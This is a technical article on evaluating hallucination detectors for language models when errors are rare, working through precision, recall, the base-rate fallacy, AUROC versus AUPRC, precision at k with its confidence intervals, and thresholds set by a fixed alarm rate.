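# Precision at top-k and fixed alarm rates: evaluating hallucination detectors when errors are rare

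## Rare errors and the arithmetic of false alarms

Researchers say that a language model or translation system hallucinates when it generates content that its source text, its context or the facts do not support. For example, a chatbot may cite a court case that does not exist, or a translation program may add a sentence absent from the original. The faulty text usually reads well. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines hallucination as fluent, grammatical output that is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. However, usage varies considerably. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), only 35% of recent papers on the subject define hallucination as confident incorrectness, and the literature also applies the word to faulty reasoning and uncertain answers. Two studies that report hallucination rates may therefore have counted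 different things.

A hallucination detector gives each output a score, and a higher score means that the output is more likely to be a hallucination. Many detectors compute the score from the model's own behavior. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several such signals, including the probability that the model assigned to its own words and how much its repeated answers to one question contradict each other. Semantic entropy refines the second signal. The model answers the same question several times, software groups the answers by meaning, and the score is −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the share of probability that falls on meaning c. If every answer names the same city, the score is 0. If the answers split evenly among five cities, it is log 5, or about 1.6. Other detectors use information from outside the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes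 the usual procedure, which is to split the output into single factual statements, check each against a reference, and combine the results into one score.

A detector flags an output when the output's score is at or above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct text. How good this tradeoff is depends heavily on how common hallucinations are, and a test set with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated outputs hides this dependence.

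### Four outcomes and five rates

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 outputs, 20 of which are hallucinations, and flags 90% of the hallucinations and 5% of the correct outputs. Each output falls into one of the four groups that Swets (2000) distinguishes for any yes-or-no diagnosis, such as a radiologist's judgment of whether a patient has cancer.

| | Hallucinations | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
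| Flagged | 18 (true positives) | 499 (false positives) | 517 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 9,481 (true negatives) | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The rates that evaluators report are ratios between these counts, and they differ mainly in what stands in the denominator.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | share of all outputs that are hallucinations | 20 / 10,000 = 0.2% |
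| Recall, or true-positive rate | share of all hallucinations that the detector flags | 18 / 20 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of correct outputs that the detector wrongly flags | 499 / 9,980 = 5% |
| Alarm rate | share of all outputs, correct or not, that the detector flags | 517 / 10,000 = 5.2% |
| Precision | share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations | 18 / 517 = 3.5% |

Recall and precision have the same numerator, the 18 hallucinations found, and are easily confused. Recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags. A person reviewing flagged outputs wants to know the precision, which is the share of those outputs that are hallucinations. Here, 499 of the 517 flagged outputs are false alarms.

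Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless in this setting. The detector is right on 18 hallucinations and 9,481 correct outputs, for an accuracy of 95.0%. A detector that never flags anything is right on all 9,980 correct outputs, for an accuracy of 99.8%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) makes the same point about events such as cardiac arrest in hospital patients: at a prevalence of 1%, a program that always predicts "no event" is 99% accurate but misses every case.

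### How precision depends on prevalence

The general formula follows from the same counting. Among N outputs there are N × prevalence hallucinations, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall. There are N × (1 − prevalence) correct outputs, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its false-positive rate. Precision is the first group of alarms divided by both groups together, and N cancels:

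precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The precision of a detector's alarms follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability. If recall stays at 90% and the false-positive rate at 5%, precision falls sharply as hallucinations become rarer.

| Prevalence | Hallucinations found per 10,000 outputs | False alarms per 10,000 outputs | Precision |
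|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |

The number of false alarms changes little below a prevalence of 10%, because nearly all outputs are already correct and the detector still flags one in twenty of them. Precision falls because there are fewer hallucinations to catch. On a balanced test set, 19 in 20 of this detector's alarms would be right, but on ordinary output with a prevalence of 0.2%, fewer than 1 in 25 would be.

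Prevalences do vary this widely. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark that ran compact language models on several sets of questions, found wrong answers in 2.5% of cases on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, and in 93% on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit false answers. The example detector would have a precision of about 32% on the first set and above 99% on the second, although flagging every answer on the second would already give 93%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) proposes a scale on which anything up to 1% counts as "extremely rare". That category includes credit card fraud, failures of telecommunications equipment and the 20 hallucinations in 10,000.

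The formula becomes easier to reason with when odds replace shares. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives

true alarms / false alarms = (prevalence / (1 − prevalence)) × (recall / false-positive rate)

In the example, the first factor, which describes the outputs, is 20/9,980, or 1 to 499. The second, which describes the detector, is 90/5, or 18. Multiplying them gives 18 true alarms for every 499 false ones. For half of all alarms to be right, the detector's recall would have to be 499 times its false-positive rate. At 90% recall, it could then wrongly flag only about 0.18% of correct outputs, or 18 of the 9,980.

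Improving recall therefore does little for precision when errors are rare. Even perfect recall would raise precision in the example only from 3.5% to 3.9%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 27%. Even if that cut also halved recall, precision would still be around 15%. Bulgakov and Turchin state formally that precision tends to zero as prevalence does, unless the false-positive rate is extremely small.

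In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, this reverses the choice between two systems. At a prevalence of 1%, a single detector reached a precision of 57%, while an ensemble of several detectors reached 13%. The ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high, and the published figures imply that its recall was only about 6% higher, far too little to compensate. The ratio of recall to false-positive rate also determines precision at a given prevalence for tools that look for invented references. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0% at a prevalence of 2%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.

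Since prevalence enters only through the first factor, two detectors with fixed thresholds rank in the same order by precision at every prevalence, provided that their recall and false-positive rates stay the same. A balanced test can therefore show which detector is more precise, but not whether either is good enough to use.

### What AUROC leaves out

Recall and false-positive rate both describe a detector at one threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against false-positive rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, called AUROC or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores above a randomly chosen correct output. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

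Because the AUROC compares one hallucination with one correct output, it is the same whether hallucinations make up half of the outputs or one in five hundred. This makes it convenient for comparing results across test sets, but precision cannot be determined from a high AUROC alone. Suppose that the scores of hallucinations and of correct outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with 90% recall at a 5% false-positive rate then has an AUROC of about 0.98, which means that, on average, about 2% of correct outputs score above a given hallucination. With 9,980 correct outputs, that is nearly 200, even though most readers would consider an AUROC of 0.98 excellent.

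The values behind that average vary widely. Under the same assumption, a threshold high enough to flag only half of the hallucinations would also flag about 17 correct outputs. With 10 true alarms and 17 false ones, precision is 37%, compared with the earlier 3.5% for the same detector on the same outputs. When errors are rare, a detector's usefulness depends on the far left of the ROC curve, where the false-positive rate is a fraction of a percent. This region contributes almost nothing to the total area under the curve.

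Even fields with much longer experience of rare events tend to report the AUC without the precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines instruments that rate a defendant's risk of violence before trial, notes that the major validation studies typically give the AUC but rarely the precision at the thresholds in use.

### The base-rate fallacy

The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) worked through this arithmetic in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, which examined the tests that clinicians used to sort patients. They argued that a test is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They also argued that nobody could tell whether most published tests did so, because base rates were "virtually never reported". According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality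 Judgments*, they had noticed that their colleagues tended to treat the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as if it were the probability of the diagnosis given the sign, which amounts to confusing recall with precision.

Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, restated the results as three conditions, with an example for each. A positive result is more likely right than wrong only if prevalence / (1 − prevalence) exceeds false-positive rate / recall, which is the odds formula above with the resulting odds set to even. In Meehl's example, a test identifies 80% of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a clinic where one patient in ten has brain damage. Among 1,000 patients, it gives 80 true alarms and 135 false ones.

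The second condition concerns whether to use a test at all. Suppose a sign catches 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. If 10% of patients are psychotic, the sign misclassifies 150 in every 1,000, whereas diagnosing no one as psychotic would misclassify 100. Comparing total errors this way assumes that both kinds of error are equally serious, as Meehl acknowledged. The same caveat applies to hallucinations, since someone who checks legal filings may gladly read many false alarms to catch one invented case.

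In Meehl's third example, a revised index for schizophrenia raises recall by 20 percentage points and the false-positive rate by only 5. With a prevalence of 10%, the revision finds 20 more patients per 1,000 people tested but mislabels 45 more people who don't have schizophrenia, so total errors rise by 25.

Computer security researchers faced the same problem in the late 1990s, with far lower prevalences. Intrusion detection programs scan a computer's activity logs for signs of an attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) begins with a medical example. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test gives the right result for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because among 10,000 people only one person is sick and the test flags about 100 healthy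 people. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and put the chance at 99%.

Axelsson then imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion touches about ten records, so the detector judges the equivalent of 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even if it caught both, it would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, a rate that would look very good on a balanced test, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and precision would fall to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate, rather than the ability to recognize attacks, limits what such a system can do.

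Axelsson assumed the prevalence in this calculation, as the paper acknowledges, and also assumed how many false alarms the person on duty would tolerate. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), drew on research about operators of power stations and paper mills to suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. No one had then tested this with security staff. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that research, but the claim that a precision of 50% is too low in practice assumes that security staff would respond to false alarms as those operators did.

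### One detector, three pools

The effect has rarely been measured outside the laboratory because people who run a detector on new material rarely know afterwards which of its alarms were false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found an exception in a detector that scanned prices rather than text. It tracked futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and accepted a date if the price jumped sharply enough to suggest that an official economic announcement had just come out. Government agencies and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publish the dates of their announcements, so Huang and colleagues could check every detection. The detector had been run on three pools of candidate dates.

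| Pool of candidate dates | Dates | Share with a real announcement | Accepted | False | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 140 | 100% | 126 | 0 | 0% |
| First Friday of each month (jobs report) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 11 | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month (inflation report) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 81.7% |

Measured precision in the third pool was 18.3%. The formula gives 17.7%, using that pool's prevalence and recall and a false-positive rate of 36%. A user who averaged the precision in the first two pools would have expected 95.5%.

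The false-positive rate of 36% is very high, and it came from a programming mistake. The detector compared price moves over two minutes with the normal variation over one second, without correcting for the longer interval, so it flagged ordinary fluctuations as events. In a simulation with a prevalence of 2%, precision was 5% for the faulty detector and 88% for one without the mistake. The figure of 82% is therefore no guide to how a competent detector behaves. The more useful lesson, from the first row of the table, is that validation in a pool where every date has an event gives no information about the false-positive rate, which decides the outcome in the third pool. The faulty detector had perfect precision on the Federal Reserve's dates because every date in that pool had an announcement, so there was nothing to flag wrongly.

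Huang and colleagues argue that recall and false-positive rate carry over from one pool to another but precision does not. In their own data, the false-positive rate was roughly stable, at about 31% on the first Fridays and 35% on the mid-month days, but recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve's dates and only about two-thirds in the other two pools, presumably because different announcements move prices by different amounts. The assumption is at least as doubtful for hallucination detectors, because both rates depend on which hallucinations and which correct outputs a test set contains. The formula can therefore correct for a change in prevalence but not for a change in the kind of text.

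### Reading the top, or fixing the share

To predict precision in ordinary use, then, an evaluator needs the prevalence there and a false-positive rate measured on the same sort of output. Both take a lot of work to measure when errors are rare. A reader of 1,000 randomly chosen outputs from the running example would find two hallucinations on average, and quite often one or none, which is too few for reliable estimates.

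Evaluators can use their reading time better in two ways, both of which start by ranking the outputs by score. The first is to read the k highest-scoring outputs and report the share that are hallucinations. This is called precision at k, or Precision@20 when k is 20. It measures precision directly on the outputs of interest, in the part of the ranking where a detector is most likely to find hallucinations, and it requires no estimate of prevalence. The second is to set the threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share of all outputs, often 1%. With 10,000 outputs, that means 100 alarms regardless of how the scores are distributed, so the people checking them know in advance how many they will have to read.

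## Precision at k: what it measures and how uncertain it is

An evaluator measures precision at k in four steps:

1. Run the detector on every output in a pool, so that each output has a score.
2. Sort the outputs from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Have people read the first k outputs and label each one as a hallucination or as correct.
4. Divide the number of hallucinations among them by k.

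In the running example, 20 of 10,000 outputs are hallucinations and the detector's scores follow two bell curves. On average, about 9 of the 20 highest-scoring outputs would be hallucinations, so Precision@20 would be about 45%. A random ordering would average 0.2%, the prevalence of hallucinations.

Only the third step takes much human time, and the amount depends on k alone. At two judgments a minute, 20 outputs take ten minutes and all 10,000 take 83 hours. The evaluator can therefore set k to the review budget, the number of flagged outputs that people can check. If a translation agency can read 50 flagged sentences a day, Precision@50 on a day's translations is the fraction of those 50 sentences that contain hallucinations.

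Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, justify the measure the same way for industrial sensors, where analysts can look at only a few alerts. They also point out that it assumes a hard cap on how many alerts analysts read, so anything ranked below the cap has no practical effect. The number of alarms is a poor guide to the work involved when false alarms come in clusters that one person can dismiss together.

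### From document search to rare stars

Precision at k comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Researchers in that field were using precision and recall by the 1950s, for systems that returned an unordered set of documents. Once search programs began to rank their results, precision depended on how far down the list the user read. Textbooks at first computed it at many ranks to draw a graph, and precision at one fixed rank became a separate result only later. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations that began in 1992, helped make it standard. For the second conference, NIST, the US standards agency, tabulated every system's precision after 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 documents.

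Astronomers have a similar problem finding rare objects, because sky surveys record the spectra of far more stars than anyone can examine. Du, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *An Efficient Method for Rare Spectra Retrieval in Astronomical Databases*, tested six methods of finding carbon stars, which are rare. They mixed the spectra of 450 known carbon stars with 100,000 spectra of other stars, a prevalence of about 0.45%. Each method received between 1 and 50 of the carbon stars as examples and ranked everything else. Because astronomers would have time to check only the top of such a list, Du and colleagues relied mainly on measures of the top ranks, including precision at k.

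In one trial with a single example star, five of the six methods had a Precision@20 of 100%. Over 50 such trials, their average AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. At an AUROC of 0.81, about 19,000 of the 100,000 ordinary spectra rank above a given carbon star on average, although none was in that method's top 20 in the first trial. Any of the five methods would have suited an astronomer with time for only 20 spectra, but someone who wanted to find nearly all of the carbon stars would have had good reason to prefer the method with an AUROC of 0.99.

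Some papers use the name "precision at k" for a different measure. Yang and colleagues justify it by the analysts' limited time, but their formula sets k to the number of true anomalies in the data. This variant is called R-precision, which NIST's tables for the second TREC introduced as "a new evaluation measure being tried". When k equals the number of true cases, each missed case leaves a place in the top k for a false alarm, so precision equals recall and a perfect ranking always scores 100%. This makes R-precision easier to compare between pools, but its k does not depend on how much people can read, and the evaluator has to know the total number of errors, which is usually unknown for natural output. In the running example, k and the number of errors are both 20, so the two measures give the same result.

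### Ceilings and the size of the pool

Let P be the number of hallucinations in the pool and h the number among the top k. Since h can be no larger than k and no larger than P,

precision at k = h / k ≤ P / k

recall at k = h / P ≤ k / P

The first limit matters when the evaluator reads more outputs than there are hallucinations, and the second matters when they read fewer. Because of these two limits, precision at k depends on the pool size even if the detector and the prevalence stay the same. The figures below are for the bell-curve detector at a prevalence of 0.2%.

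| Outputs in the pool | Hallucinations | Highest possible Precision@20 | Expected Precision@20 | Highest possible recall | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 10% | 8% | 100% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 100% | 45% | 100% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 100% | 94% | 10% | 9% |

The detector looks useless in the first row and excellent in the third because a larger pool contains more hallucinations with extreme scores, which fill more of the top 20 places. An evaluator could therefore raise Precision@20 from 45% to 94% by running the same detector on ten times as much text.

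Search researchers noticed this effect in 1997, when seven groups at TREC ran their systems on a 20-gigabyte collection and on a 2-gigabyte subset of it. Precision at 20 was higher on the large collection for all seven, by 39% on average. Hawking and Robertson later found that it rose because the large collection had more relevant documents to fill the top ranks.

The ceiling also explains some scores that look poor. One system from the University of Massachusetts at the second TREC had a precision of 58% after 20 documents but only 17% after 1,000. The 50 search topics had 10,785 relevant documents, or about 216 each, so no system could have averaged more than about 22% at 1,000, and this one had found 77% of all the relevant documents.

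In a small pool, the ceiling also varies by chance. A pool of 1,000 outputs from a source with a prevalence of 0.2% contains two hallucinations on average, but about one such pool in seven contains none, so every detector scores zero on it. A Precision@20 therefore means little without the pool size, and comparing two detectors on it is fair only if both ranked the same pool. Precision largely stops depending on pool size when k grows in proportion to the pool or when the alarm rate is fixed. For example, reading the top 0.2% gives an expected precision of about 45% in all three rows.

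### Order, omissions and ties

Precision@k ignores the order of outputs within the top k. A detector that ranks ten hallucinations first and ten correct outputs next has a Precision@20 of 50%. A detector that ranks the ten correct outputs first has the same score, although a reader who stopped early would much prefer the first detector. Du and colleagues also reported a measure that depends on order. It adds up the precision at the rank of each hallucination in the top k, then divides the sum by k, or by the number of hallucinations in the pool (P) if that is smaller. With at least 20 hallucinations in the pool, the first detector would score 0.50 and the second 0.17.

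Hallucinations ranked below k don't affect precision at k. Nine hallucinations in the top 20 could be nine of the ten in a pool or nine of a thousand. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to read some of the outputs ranked below k and estimate how many hallucinations the detector missed.

Ties are a more practical problem, because many detectors produce coarse scores. If a model answers each question five times and the detector computes semantic entropy from how often each meaning occurs, only seven different scores are possible. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 outputs share the highest score. The "top 20" is then an arbitrary choice from those 300, and if the software leaves tied outputs in their original order, it may be the first 20 tied outputs in the file. Yang and colleagues' formula avoids this choice by counting every output that scores at least as high as the k-th, but then people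 have to read 300 outputs instead of 20. Drawing 20 at random from the tied group avoids the extra reading and gives an unbiased estimate of the whole group's precision.

### How uncertain the count is

If people have labeled the top 20 correctly and found nine hallucinations, Precision@20 for that pool is exactly 45%, with no sampling error, because they read all 20. The figure is uncertain only as a prediction of the detector's Precision@20 on the next pool from the same source.

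The usual way to express it is a confidence interval for a proportion, and for small counts the Wilson interval works well. With p = h/k and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/(2k) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/k + z²/(4k²))) / (1 + z²/k)

The Wilson interval contains every true precision that would put the observed p within 1.96 standard errors of it. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/k), is unreliable when p is at or near 0% or 100%. For the five astronomical methods with 20 carbon stars out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%.

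| k | Interval if 10% are hallucinations | Interval if 50% are | Interval if 90% are | Width at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% to 30% | 30% to 70% | 70% to 97% | 40 points |
| 100 | 6% to 17% | 40% to 60% | 83% to 94% | 19 points |
| 500 | 8% to 13% | 46% to 54% | 87% to 92% | 9 points |

Twenty labels are enough to show that a detector does better than chance. At a prevalence of 0.2%, 20 randomly chosen outputs would include two or more hallucinations less than once in 1,000 tries, so even two hits are strong evidence. But 20 labels give only a rough estimate of the detector's precision, since the interval for two hits in 20 runs from 3% to 30%.

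Twenty labels are also too few to separate two detectors of similar quality. Suppose both have a true precision of 50% and their top-20 lists share no outputs. In more than a quarter of comparisons, one would lead by at least four hits, for example 12 to 8. When the lists overlap, each shared output needs only one label and cancels out of the difference, so the comparison is more reliable for the same amount of reading.

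A tighter estimate of Precision@20 requires labeling the top 20 from several pools of the same size. Five pools give 100 labels, and the second row of the table then applies approximately. Labeling further down the same ranking does not narrow the interval, because it measures precision at a larger k. In the running example, expected precision falls from 45% at k = 20 to 14% at k = 100 and under 4% at k = 500, where the top 500 include 18 of the 20 hallucinations.

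The Wilson interval applies only approximately because it treats the k labels as independent draws with one fixed chance of being a hallucination. But even if the outputs in a pool are independent, the score needed to reach the top 20 changes from pool to pool, and the expected precision changes with it. A binomial calculation leaves out this variation. For the bell-curve detector, it gives a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points for Precision@20, while the actual figure across new pools of 10,000 outputs would be about 13.

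Dependence between outputs can matter more. If one garbled document produces eight of the top 20 outputs, those eight will probably all be hallucinations or all be correct, and the evaluator has much less evidence than 20 independent labels would provide.

Resampling the whole pool, known as bootstrapping, handles both problems better. Software draws 10,000 outputs at random from the 10,000 in the pool, putting each one back before the next draw, so some outputs appear several times and others not at all. It sorts this new pool, computes Precision@20 and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. If outputs from one document tend to fail together, the software should draw whole documents.

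Resampling requires slightly more reading, because an output ranked 25th can enter the top 20 when others drop out. Labels down to rank 30 are enough for about 98% of the resampled pools. The method fails when all of those labels agree, because every resample then gives the same estimate. In that case the Wilson interval is more informative, even though it relies on approximations.

### Stability in retrieval experiments

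Researchers in information retrieval have tested how reliably such measures pick the better of two systems. In that field, a system ranks documents separately for each of many queries, and researchers average the results. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, examined how often different queries would reverse a comparison between two systems. They compared several measures with average precision, which averages the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counting zero for any relevant document the system failed to retrieve.

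Lecture slides by Gultekin, Golge and colleagues explain the calculation. Nine retrieval methods form 36 pairs, and running them on 21 query sets gives 756 comparisons. For each pair, the method that wins on more query sets counts as truly better, and each win by the other method counts as an error. Differences below a chosen size count as ties. In the slides' example for average precision, 16 of the 756 comparisons (2.1%) were errors.

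Buckley and Voorhees found that precision at 30 documents had about twice the average error rate of average precision. Their results supported the working rule that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and preferably 50, but not when the measure is precision at 10. They advised researchers who use precision at 10 to have many more than 50 queries, or a very large difference in scores, before calling one system better. In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) measured error rates directly for up to 25 queries and extrapolated to larger numbers. The rates were higher than they had anticipated. *Evaluation Effort, Reliability and Reusability in XML* reports that in searches of structured documents, too, measures of precision in the top ranks were more error-prone, particularly with few queries or incomplete labels.

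This is probably because average precision changes whenever a relevant document moves above or below an irrelevant one, while precision at 10 changes only when a document enters or leaves the top 10. The advice applies only loosely to hallucination detectors, because a search system's performance can vary between queries for reasons that have no counterpart in a pool of translations. Still, 50 queries with 10 documents each give 500 labels per system, and Buckley and Voorhees thought that was too few to establish anything but a very large difference. Inspecting one top-20 list gives 20 labels and is equivalent to testing a single query.

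### AUROC, average precision and the dispute over imbalance

Average precision is also the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC falls as hallucinations become rarer. For the bell-curve detector, AUPRC is about 0.98 when half the outputs are hallucinations and about 0.43 when 0.2% are.

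This difference is why many recommend preferring precision-recall measures for rare events. In a well-known paper, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that a precision-recall plot is more informative than a ROC plot when one class is much larger than the other. A precision-recall plot directly shows false alarms that can be hard to see in an excellent ROC plot.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the broader claim that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models whenever the classes are unbalanced. They start by writing the two areas in matching form:

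AUROC = 1 − average of [false-positive rate]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [false-positive rate / alarm rate]

Both averages use thresholds set at the scores of the hallucinations. They differ only in the division by the alarm rate and in a prevalence factor, which is the same for every detector tested on a given pool. Dividing by the alarm rate multiplies the false-positive rate by 500 at a threshold that flags 0.2% of outputs, but by only about 19 at a threshold that flags 5.2%. AUPRC therefore gives far more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

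McDermott and colleagues then consider correcting one small mistake, where a detector ranks a correct output immediately above a hallucination. They prove that swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more when the pair is nearer the top. The following table shows these changes for the running example, along with the change in Precision@20, when the swap involves the 1st, 10th or 18th hallucination in the ranking. AUPRC is computed as average precision.

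| Gain from swapping the outputs at | AUROC | Average precision | Precision@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ranks 1 and 2 | 0.000005 | 0.025 | 0 |
| ranks 20 and 21 | 0.000005 | 0.0012 | 0.05 |
| ranks 500 and 501 | 0.000005 | 0.0000036 | 0 |

The right choice between these weightings depends on how people will use the ranking, and the rarity of errors alone can't determine it. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when a model's use is not yet known, and also when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, as in early cancer screening. Users doing such screening would set a low threshold, so mistakes near the top of the ranking would hardly affect which cases they miss. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and only the best candidates go forward, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly experiments. An editor who can check 20 flagged outputs has needs like the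 chemists', while those of a law firm that must catch every invented citation are closer to those of cancer screening.

In their simulations with two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other of 1%, choosing improvements by AUPRC favored the first group, and in the more realistic version it made the ranking within the second group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved both about equally. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias grew with the difference in prevalence. Precision at k probably carries the same risk. If a pool combines translations from a language with many hallucinations and one with few, the first language may fill most of the top 20, and a detector could score well without working on the second at all.

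The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument is about the precision-recall plot, which shows what precision to expect at each level of recall, and it holds for that purpose. McDermott and colleagues accept that a high AUROC can mislead readers about performance, but they object to using the area under the precision-recall curve as a general rule for choosing between models. They found 424 papers that state this rule. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only works that never make the claim. The source that these papers cite most often argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative under imbalance, but it does not make that claim about the area under the curve.

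Precision at k is more directly useful than AUROC or AUPRC to an evaluator who can review only k outputs, because both areas include thresholds that nobody would use. AUROC and AUPRC also require a label for every output in the pool, or at least a good estimate of where all the hallucinations are. In the running example, that means 10,000 labels instead of 20, so evaluators can normally compute them only on test sets whose errors they already know.

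## Setting the threshold by a fixed alarm rate

To set a threshold by alarm rate, an evaluator runs the detector on a sample of ordinary outputs and sorts their scores. For a 1% alarm rate, the threshold is the 99th percentile, which is the 100th-highest score in a sample of 10,000. The detector will then flag about 1% of later outputs from the same source.

The calculation uses only the scores, so the sample doesn't need labels. It also sets every detector in a comparison to the same alarm rate, even if one produces probabilities between 0 and 1 and another produces an entropy with no fixed upper limit.

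A threshold set by a fixed alarm rate often replaces a default that suits a different mixture of outputs. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, trained a small classifier to recognize translations largely unrelated to the source text. They used roughly equal numbers of hallucinated and correct examples, and the default threshold was a probability of 0.5. To test this and other classifiers on ordinary text, they translated 10,000 English news sentences into Chinese and set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of the translations, or about 100.

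A probability of 0.5 means even odds only when hallucinations are as common as they were in the training data. If the bell-curve detector from the running example had learned from balanced data, then at a prevalence of 0.2%, an output it scored at 0.5 would have about a 1 in 500 chance of being a hallucination. A threshold of 0.5 would flag about 730 of the 10,000 outputs.

On a fixed pool, flagging 1% of the outputs is the same as reading the top k, with k equal to 1% of the pool. The two methods differ on new outputs, because an evaluator can apply a threshold to each output as soon as the model produces it, while a top-k list requires a complete pool. However, a threshold does not fix the exact number of alarms. Even if the true alarm rate is exactly 1%, the next 10,000 outputs will usually trigger between 80 and 120 alarms.

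### Alarm rate and false-positive rate

An alarm rate of 1% is a share of all outputs, while a false-positive rate of 1% is a share of the correct ones only. The alarm rate adds true and false alarms together, so it equals the denominator of the precision formula:

alarm rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

and therefore

alarm rate − false-positive rate = prevalence × (recall − false-positive rate)

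The difference between the two rates can't exceed the prevalence of hallucinations, so the rates are nearly equal when hallucinations are much rarer than alarms. Otherwise the gap can grow quickly, as it does for the bell-curve detector.

| Prevalence | Alarm rate when the false-positive rate is 1% | False-positive rate when the alarm rate is 1% | Recall when the alarm rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
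| 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.86% | 71% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.40% | 61% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 0.001% | 10% |
| 50% | 37% | under 0.0001% | 2% |

The formula also gives the number of flagged reviews reported in *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in scientific peer reviews. There, a detector with 100% recall and a 22.1% false-positive rate flagged 272 of 1,161 real reviews, 20 of which contained hallucinations.

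Setting a false-positive rate requires outputs known to be correct. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to plot the ROC curve on held-out samples and choose the threshold that gives the highest recall while keeping the false-positive rate within the limit.

A false-positive limit as low as 1% requires very accurate labels. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find invented names, dates and citations, using labels from a language model that could search the web. When they planted known errors in text, the labeling process missed 19% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unaltered entities as hallucinated. If it made mistakes at the same rates on ordinary text in which 10% of entities were hallucinated, about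 2.5% of the entities it labeled as correct would be hallucinations. A perfect detector would flag these, so it would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 2.5%.

An unlabeled sample avoids this problem when errors are rare. If a detector does better than chance, its false-positive rate is no higher than its alarm rate, so an alarm rate of 1% on ordinary outputs means a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

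### Recall at 1% false positives

Many papers nevertheless fix the false-positive rate and report recall at that rate. Neither the false-positive rate nor recall depends directly on prevalence, so researchers can measure both on a test set enriched with hallucinations. A 1% alarm rate would make little sense on such a set. If half the outputs in the set were hallucinations, even a perfect detector could reach a recall of only 2%.

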